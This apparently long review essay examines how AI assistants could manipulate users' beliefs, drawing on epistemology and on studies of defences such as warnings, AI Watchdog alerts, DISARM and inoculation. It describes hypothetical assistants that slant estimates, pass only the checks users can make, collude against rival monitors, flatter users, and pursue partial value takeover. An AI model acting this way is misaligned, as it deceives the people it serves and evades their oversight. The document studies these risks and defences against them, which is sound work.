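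Suppose each source estimates the quality of the adviser's record on a scale from 0 to 100, with errors that have a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²/n, so it becomes more accurate as sources are added. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent sources would give. That number is

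n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Six sources with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.9) = 6 / 5.5, or about 1.1 independent sources. The five extra sources together add about a tenth of what one independent source would.

| Correlation between errors | Six sources are worth | A hundred sources are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 |
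| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If σ is 10 points and the politician believes the six sources are independent, she will expect their average to be off by about 4 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it will typically be off by 9.6 points. She would be nearly as badly informed as if she had read one report, but much more confident.

The formula assumes a case that is favorable to her, in which errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If the AI system pushes all six estimates down by 20 points, the average will be 20 points too low, and adding more sources that it has pushed down by the same amount won't correct it.

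She also can't tell the correlation from how often the sources agree. Six honest witnesses to a car crash will agree about the colour of the car because they all saw it. To find out whether sources share their errors, someone has to ask them questions with known answers and see whether they make the same mistakes. That requires at least one way of knowing the answers that is independent of the sources.

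### Can a source vouch for itself?

The politician might look up how often the assistant had been right. If she learned the outcomes from the assistant's reports, she would be relying on it to confirm its own reliability.

The philosopher William Alston (1986) called such reasoning epistemically circular. To show that eyesight is reliable, someone could list many times when she seemed to see a cup and there was one. She knows the cups were there only because she saw them, so her argument already relies on eyesight. It isn't circular in the usual sense, because her conclusion is not one of her premises. Alston argued that she could still be justified in her conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable. He later acknowledged that this is little help in choosing between sources, because a crystal-ball gazer could defend the ball in the same way.

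Jonathan Vogel (2000) described a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Every time she looks at it, she notes what it reads and, relying on the gauge, how much fuel is in the tank. The two always match, so after a few weeks she concludes that the gauge is very accurate. Her reasoning seems plainly wrong, since she has learned nothing about the gauge. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to work, every step in her reasoning is reliable, so the theory seems to imply that she knows it works.

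Some philosophers reply that people can't avoid circularity altogether. People check their eyesight using touch and more eyesight, and their memory using other memories. If circularity ruled out a source, people could trust hardly any. Michael Titelbaum (2010) explained that the driver's method is flawed because it could never have counted against the gauge, even if the gauge had been broken. His explanation doesn't rule out sources such as eyesight, because ordinary checks can show that eyesight is wrong, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight.

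A user's check on an assistant is useful only if it could expose a bad one. Asking the assistant to argue the other side is a weak check if she knows nothing else about the subject, because a dishonest assistant can offer feeble counterarguments. Comparing its weather forecasts with the actual weather is a better check, because she would see when the forecasts were wrong.

Barnes's assistant bot would pass every test of that kind. Someone who trusted it on questions she couldn't check would be assuming that it was as reliable on those as on the questions she could check. That reasoning isn't circular, and with a human adviser the assumption is often fair, because carelessness and dishonesty tend to show up in small matters too. But it would fail for a system that could predict which answers she was able to check.

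### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Suppose the woman in the benefits example discovers that she supports automated decisions largely because her employer happened to buy one assistant rather than another. With the other assistant, she would probably have opposed them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar worry about his own education. He accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that was widely accepted at Oxford, where he had studied, and suspected he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

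Roger White (2010) doubted that learning where a belief came from does much by itself to undermine it. Many well-founded beliefs have accidental causes. A man may know about evolution only because his parents moved to a town with a good school. White argued that when a belief's origin is troubling, it is usually for another reason, such as the discovery that equally capable people disagree.

Katia Vavova (2018) proposed a rule for telling the cases apart. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. Under this rule, the woman should revise her view if she learns that the assistant promotes automated decisions whatever the facts are, because it would have led her to the same view even if that view were false. Learning only that the assistant influenced her isn't enough, since it may have done so by informing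 her.

The rule is less helpful when the influence is very broad. To conclude that the assistant misled her, the woman needs some beliefs that it has not distorted, perhaps about what counts as good evidence or whom to trust. The more of these beliefs it has shaped, the fewer she can draw on for an independent reason to think she was mistaken. If it had shaped all of them, she would have no good independent reason, and the rule would not require her to change her mind.

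Vavova's supporters can answer that a rule for reasonable belief does not have to guarantee true belief, and that it must avoid the sceptical conclusion that people should give up every belief they cannot verify independently. This is a good defence of the rule, but it means accepting that a person could reason without mistakes and still never discover a sufficiently thorough manipulation.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

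C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguished epistemic bubbles, in which people do not hear the other side, from echo chambers, in which they hear it but have learned to distrust it. The selective assistant creates a bubble because its users never come across the four missing findings, though hearing about them from a friend may end it.

An assistant could build an echo chamber by telling a user, over many months, that critics of automated decisions are mostly officials protecting their jobs. When she then met such a critic, the criticism would match what the assistant had led her to expect, so hearing the other side might make her trust the assistant more and strengthen its influence over her.

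Nguyen thought that people could escape an echo chamber by setting aside all their beliefs about whom to trust and starting again with equal trust in everyone. His example was Derek Black, who grew up as a rising figure in American white nationalism and left the movement after repeated dinner invitations from a Jewish fellow student. But a fresh start helps only if most of the sources outside the echo chamber are sound. If one AI system had informed most of a society's newspapers, colleagues and websites, someone who started again by trusting them all equally could end up with the same beliefs as before.

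The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that echo chambers are a problem because of the unreliable sources people inside them listen to, not because of their structure. Astronomers, for example, are right to dismiss astrologers before hearing them out. If she is right, nobody can identify manipulation just by observing that an assistant's users distrust its critics, because an honest assistant would also warn its users about unreliable critics.

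### Rival AIs

Even one source that the AI system had not shaped would make it easier to tell manipulation from learning. The most obvious candidate is another company's AI. Similar models can be more useful for this than the formula for correlated sources suggests.

Suppose two assistants each rate a policy from 0 to 100, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9. As confirmation, the second adds almost nothing, since the pair is worth only 1.05 independent sources. But when a user subtracts one rating from the other, the errors they share cancel out. The difference has a standard deviation of

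10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 4.5 points.

If one company secretly slanted its assistant by 15 points, the gap would be more than three times the usual difference, and a careful user could notice it. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the same slant could easily pass for chance. Comparing similar rivals is therefore a poor way to confirm a claim, but it can reveal a slant that only one of them has, though not one they share.

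Current models seem to influence people in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the six models changed people's views, and they cite earlier research that found different models' political biases to be highly correlated. Participants still rated GPT-5's answers clearly less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than those of most other models. A user who tried several chatbots might therefore think she had consulted a range of opinions when they had all influenced her in much the same way. Some of that shared influence was probably sound, since it resembled the effect of deliberation.

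Future AI systems with aims of their own might not expose one another's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that a rival would have to want to reveal the lie and be able to do so. Systems with different goals might still find it useful to cooperate. And if a politician's main AI assistant decides what reaches her, it can leave out a rival's warning or summarise it unfairly.

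Even if the warning reached her, she would have to decide which system to believe. According to the post, people might distrust every AI system, put all their trust in one, or dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake. It suggests giving AI systems with conflicting goals the job of catching each other's lies, and not letting copies of one system share a large memory that they could use to coordinate. Its author also hopes researchers can develop good procedures for AI systems to debate in front of a human judge, but does not regard debate as foolproof.

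### Physical reality and human disagreement

People can check some claims without asking any AI system. If an assistant says that automated decisions will cut the wait for benefits from twelve weeks to four, people who apply will find out how long they wait. This works best when the result comes quickly and people can see it for themselves. They can't see for themselves whether the decisions are fair across the whole country, so they would have to rely on statistics that an AI system may have compiled. No measurement would settle whether a human ought to make such decisions, because that is a question about values.

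Physical evidence can also take a long time to change minds. The post about persuasive AI gives the example of tobacco executives, who kept claiming that smoking was safe. Smokers were dying meanwhile, but no individual death showed that smoking had caused it.

Disagreement between people can be a warning even when nobody knows who is right. If two sisters used to agree about most things and now disagree about automated decisions, and the main difference between them is which assistant they use, both have a reason to look at the evidence again. White thought this kind of disagreement should worry people. But the warning only works if some people use a different system or none, and still talk to the others. If everyone's views moved together, the sisters would go on agreeing and get no such warning.

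Books and newspapers from before 2022 would still contain opposing views, because no chatbot influenced them. However, they contain little about automated benefit decisions, and a reader who asked her AI assistant to find the relevant passages would again be letting it choose the evidence.

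## Can people be helped to notice and resist?

Helping people notice an AI system's influence does not necessarily help them resist it. In the autocomplete experiments, people who had read a warning about the assistant's bias moved towards its position anyway. People can also turn down a slanted suggestion without recognising the slant, so a study that measures only whether people notice gives little evidence about whether they resist, and vice versa.

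### Four defences and what each improved

The simplest defence is a short warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand asked 3,208 Americans for their opinion on a political topic, had them discuss it with an AI model, and then asked again. The model had instructions to change their view by arguing against the side they had taken, or for a randomly chosen side if they had started near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

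In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that included a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. In another group, which was also told which side the AI would take, the reduction was only slightly larger, at 3.5 points.

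Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the shift by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval, 37 to 60), an average of the percentages from 32 comparisons. The average reduction was 2.1 points, while people without a warning shifted by 8.4 points on average. These two averages weight the experiments differently, so dividing one by the other would be wrong, but they still make "about half" less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The results cover only resistance, not whether warned people became better at spotting slanted arguments.

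*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that works during the conversation. In the study, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to prepare a work presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed a manipulative script, such as flattering the user, or praising one hotel while describing its rival in a single flat sentence. A separate AI model read every reply, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barked and named the suspected tactic.

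One group could dismiss these alerts, while another had to write a response before continuing. Two groups saw no alerts but read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and a control group had no help. The control group followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7 per cent in the group with dismissible alerts. Half of the control group chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its rival, but only 13 per cent of the group with dismissible alerts did. The other defences had smaller effects that could be due to chance, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from them.

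The alerts did not make people better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and the alerts did not clearly change this. People who have just received an alert may see no point in flagging the message themselves. But when asked how much manipulation there had been, the group with dismissible alerts also gave about the same rating as the control group, even though they had received an average of about 13 alerts each.

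In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that explains each manipulative tactic as a chatbot uses it. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot that had a harmful hidden aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, explained how it might affect the reader and named the aim it might serve.

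Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. The interface also helped people notice the slant. They rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less. But they challenged its motives in fewer than one in 20 of their messages, and did not push back at all in 40 per cent of them.

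This is the most impressive result of the four, but DISARM did not have to detect the chatbot's tactics, because the chatbot chose one before writing each reply and the interface displayed it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than expected by chance. A company with a hidden aim would not reveal its chatbot's plans. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them after reading on the screen that it was manipulative.

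*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people learn about a hidden persuasion method. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt to the data. The researchers revealed this halfway through.

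Before the disclosure, people rated the adapting chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. Afterwards the difference was 0.3 points, and both versions got lower ratings. But people's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position about as much after the disclosure as before it. One participant knew about the sensors but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with" the data. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect on attitudes. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, the lower ratings may also partly reflect fatigue or familiarity.

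| Defence | Noticing | Resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a political conversation | Not measured | Shift reduced by about half |
| Dismissible alerts from AI Watchdog | No clear improvement | 53.7% of manipulative suggestions followed, compared with 71.7% |
| DISARM's explanations of tactics | Advice rated more biased | Shift of 3.3 points, compared with 15.3 |
| Disclosure of hidden sensors | Chatbot rated less persuasive | No detectable change |

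### Why one warning helped and others failed

Orchinik and Rand's participants stated a view, the AI argued against it, and they could answer back. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, people were writing their own essays. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the researchers think the slant takes hold because users in effect write the biased view themselves. A warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but they may not think to question what they wrote themselves.

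The persuasion was also more obvious in the political conversations than in autocomplete. After a message or two, most people could probably tell which side the AI was on, which would explain why telling them the side in advance added almost nothing to the general warning. Most autocomplete users found the suggestions balanced, so even someone who believed the warning would have had trouble deciding which suggestions to discount.

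The wording of a warning may also matter. Orchinik and Rand warned people that an AI model can have a motive to persuade and might do so by presenting evidence selectively. Accounts differ on how specific the autocomplete warning was. In a medical task, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, compared two ways of presenting the same information about an AI's accuracy. People followed fewer wrong suggestions, and picked up less of the AI's bias, when the researchers emphasised how often it was wrong instead of how often it was right.

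But even a clear, specific warning can fail. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some had a banner on screen throughout, with a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who had the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warning, though not a large one.

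These results suggest that warnings work best when people have their own view or evidence to set against the AI's. The flattering chatbot took the user's side, so the user had no opposing view to defend. Many shoppers in the book experiment probably had no favourite to defend either, and labels and a warning also made no clear difference there. But the experiments differed in many other ways, which might also explain the results. Giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people writing with the slanted assistant would test this explanation directly.

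*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022), a study of news articles, found that a warning and highlighted passages made readers more aware of bias but hardly changed their attitudes. This is limited evidence that people can notice influence without resisting it, because the articles' slant had not clearly moved readers' attitudes in the first place, leaving little influence to resist.

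If the explanation is right, warnings help least against the kind of influence that drift would involve. Users rarely see an assistant that summarises the news or helps write letters as an opponent, and they have no firm view yet on many questions.

### How long protection lasts

Psychological inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for manipulation by showing them weakened examples of it. In the online game Bad News, for instance, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation. The LessWrong post *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* (2026) calls inoculation the best-supported defence against manipulation. It cites an analysis of 33 experiments with about 37,000 people, in which games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical of everything.

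The protection starts to fade within about two weeks, according to one analysis the post cites. Another study found that texts and videos keep working for roughly a month, while the effect of games fades sooner. Reminders, which researchers call boosters, can extend the protection, but if each one lasted a month, a person would need about two dozen to stay protected for two years.

Prebunking videos can reach people on a large scale, and one field study showed them to 5.4 million YouTube users. But people may stop paying attention to frequent reminders. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people got used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings' appearance changed.

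Most of this evidence concerns how people judge single posts and headlines, but in a long conversation manipulative replies are mixed with useful ones. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who read the briefings, a form of inoculation, followed about 60 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7 per cent in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, and the whole session took only 30 to 40 minutes.

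Inoculation can also help people notice manipulation without making them better judges of what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 participants in which people learned to identify emotional manipulation. They became better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Someone trained to recognise emotional language would have little protection against an assistant that uses neutral language but leaves out half the evidence.

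### Habits that might reveal drift

Each of the four defence studies lasted a single session, so none tested protection against slow drift in people's views. To notice such drift, people would need epistemic self-defence, meaning habits and tools for spotting and resisting unwanted influence on their beliefs. Four habits seem promising, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

#### Dated records

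A dated record would guard against people misremembering their old opinions. Before consulting an assistant, someone could rate their support for letting AI systems decide court cases, write down their reasons and date the page. But the experiments on memory do not show that people would use such a record well.

Her reasons may be more useful than her ratings. If her view has moved by 30 points after two years, she can check whether each of her old reasons still convinces her. She may have learned that one was false. But if she still finds them all convincing and had just stopped thinking about them, she has more cause to suspect the assistant's choice of evidence.

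Someone who records a rating of her opinion every week could also become stubborn. She may repeat the previous number to be consistent, and so fail to learn from good arguments. Putting the old entries away until a fixed date would reduce this problem.

#### Sources chosen in advance

In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, readers rated articles as less biased when the articles matched their own politics, much as listeners did in the prohibition experiment. A woman who has drifted towards her assistant's position may therefore choose new sources that share it.

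She could avoid this by deciding in January which sources she will consult on a question in December, such as one newspaper from each side and a specialist whose work she respects. She would then be using her earlier judgement to choose the evidence. This idea is based on experiments on how people perceive bias, which did not test whether such a list protects anyone. The list would also preserve any prejudices she had in January, and it would help much less if the newspapers and the specialist had come to rely on the same assistant she does.

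#### Time without AI

Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's answer gives people a baseline, but it does not seem to be enough to prevent drift. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's in every round, and their answers still drifted towards the AI's bias.

Taking a break afterwards may not undo the influence either. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system on a simulated medical diagnosis task went on to make the same kind of errors without it. The task was unfamiliar, so people may have learned the wrong rule from the AI, which is different from changing an established opinion.

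A break from the assistant would reverse only the temporary part of its influence. In the earlier example of weekly persuasion, if all of the influence fades, a month without the assistant would cut the woman's 2.6-point shift to about 1 point. If 14 per cent of each shift is permanent, the same break after two years would cut her shift only from about 9 points to about 8, because most of it would be permanent by then.

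#### Friends who say when someone has changed

Clinicians report that families and colleagues often notice first when a chatbot user's convictions are changing. A user could therefore ask a friend in advance to tell her when she seems to have changed her mind, since friends may otherwise keep quiet out of politeness. The friend should write down what she thinks at the start, because his memory is fallible. He should also use a different assistant, or none, because the same assistant might shift both their views in the same direction.

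Solomon Asch's older experiments on conformity provide evidence that a single dissenter helps people trust their own judgement. Participants judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. According to *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, participants went along with a unanimous group about 33 per cent of the time, but only 5 to 10 per cent when one other person disagreed. The dissenter reduced conformity even when he was wrong too. The post therefore recommends keeping friends outside any single group.

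Those participants could see the lines for themselves, but someone whose views have drifted may believe that her friend is the one who has changed. Friends are also more likely to object to changes they dislike. A conservative friend might quickly notice her drifting to the left but see a drift to the right as good sense.

### What vigilance costs

People will eventually ignore a defence that raises too many false alarms, and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when manipulation is rare. In the AI Watchdog group with dismissible alerts, the detector caught about 87 per cent of the scripted manipulation, but it also flagged about 23 per cent of the other replies. If one in 100 of an ordinary chatbot's replies were manipulative, the same detector would raise about 9 correct alarms and 224 false ones per 1,000 replies. A few of the detector's apparent errors were probably correct,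 because the chatbot occasionally manipulated people without a script, but there were too few of these to change the conclusion.

Vigilance can also lead people to reject accurate information and keep false beliefs. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT discussed people's misconceptions with them. It was less successful at correcting those misconceptions when people had read that it was biased against their party.

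A good defence against AI persuasion would make people more discerning instead of harder to persuade of anything. Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. But the warning halved the AI's influence on topics that have reasonable arguments on both sides, so people may have ignored good arguments as well as bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future research should test whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion.

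Checking takes time, too. An official who asks an assistant 40 questions a day would need more than three hours to check every answer, at five minutes each. Like the politicians in the post about persuasive AI, she would fall behind rivals who trusted their assistants. She could instead check two random answers a day in ten minutes. But if one answer in 100 were slanted, she would check a slanted one only about once every 50 working days, and might not recognise it. Random checks would be far more useful if officials shared their results, because a thousand of them would together check about 20 slanted answers a day.

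In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes considers giving people critical thinking techniques and ways to verify that they are talking to a human, but concludes that this "seems unlikely to scale well". She does not explain why, but inoculation wears off quickly and checking takes time, both of which support her view. Everyone would have to keep practising, while a company could improve its AI system once and deploy it to all of its users.

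She prefers to have AI systems identify manipulative content, so that people can filter what they see. She suggests, for example, a tool that rewrites texts and videos to convey the same ideas without the charisma or rhetoric. AI Watchdog is an early example of such a filter, and DISARM shows how much a filter might achieve if it could reliably detect manipulation. So far, neither people nor AI models can consistently detect manipulation from a conversation alone.

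A filter also needs supervision. The barking dog changed people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a company could use the same method to steer people. A monitor that reads every conversation could also identify which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend independent audits and software that runs on the user's device.

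Barnes describes a further risk, that people who fear manipulation by other groups' AI systems will protect themselves and their children by accepting only content that matches their own ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into isolated groups that can no longer cooperate. People in these groups would be well protected against persuasion by outsiders but hardly at all against persuasion by their own group.

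### Influence that people see and accept

All these defences assume that people will want to resist once they notice the influence. In *partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace describes a case where they might not. She imagines an AI system whose goal is for things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design an appealing flag with that pattern or invent a slang word for it. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could also treat liking the stripes as normal.

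Grace argues that partial influence is worth having for the system, since even 1 per cent of the world might give it roughly 1 per cent of the future in expectation. This influence would be much easier to see than a secret plan, so the public might detect it early. But detection would not protect people who liked the stripes or thought them too trivial to oppose.

One commenter objected that the danger depends on what the system values. Red stripes are harmless, but a system might want people to spend all their time making them. People may also accept a small change willingly, then judge the next one by values the system has already influenced.

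Something similar can happen with an AI system that people enjoy using. They may still welcome a chatbot's flattery even when they know it flatters everyone. In the sycophancy experiment, the banner made people trust the chatbot less, but they felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner.

Users' attachment to an AI model can affect a company's decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some comparing the change to losing a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users protested again when the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

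Some of these users preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it, and their protests are not evidence that it had changed anyone's political or moral beliefs. But the model's tendency to please people had been widely reported, so many of them probably knew about it, and a warning would have told them little new. They were not defending the extremely flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI had withdrawn partly because users complained. User complaints also persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back in August.
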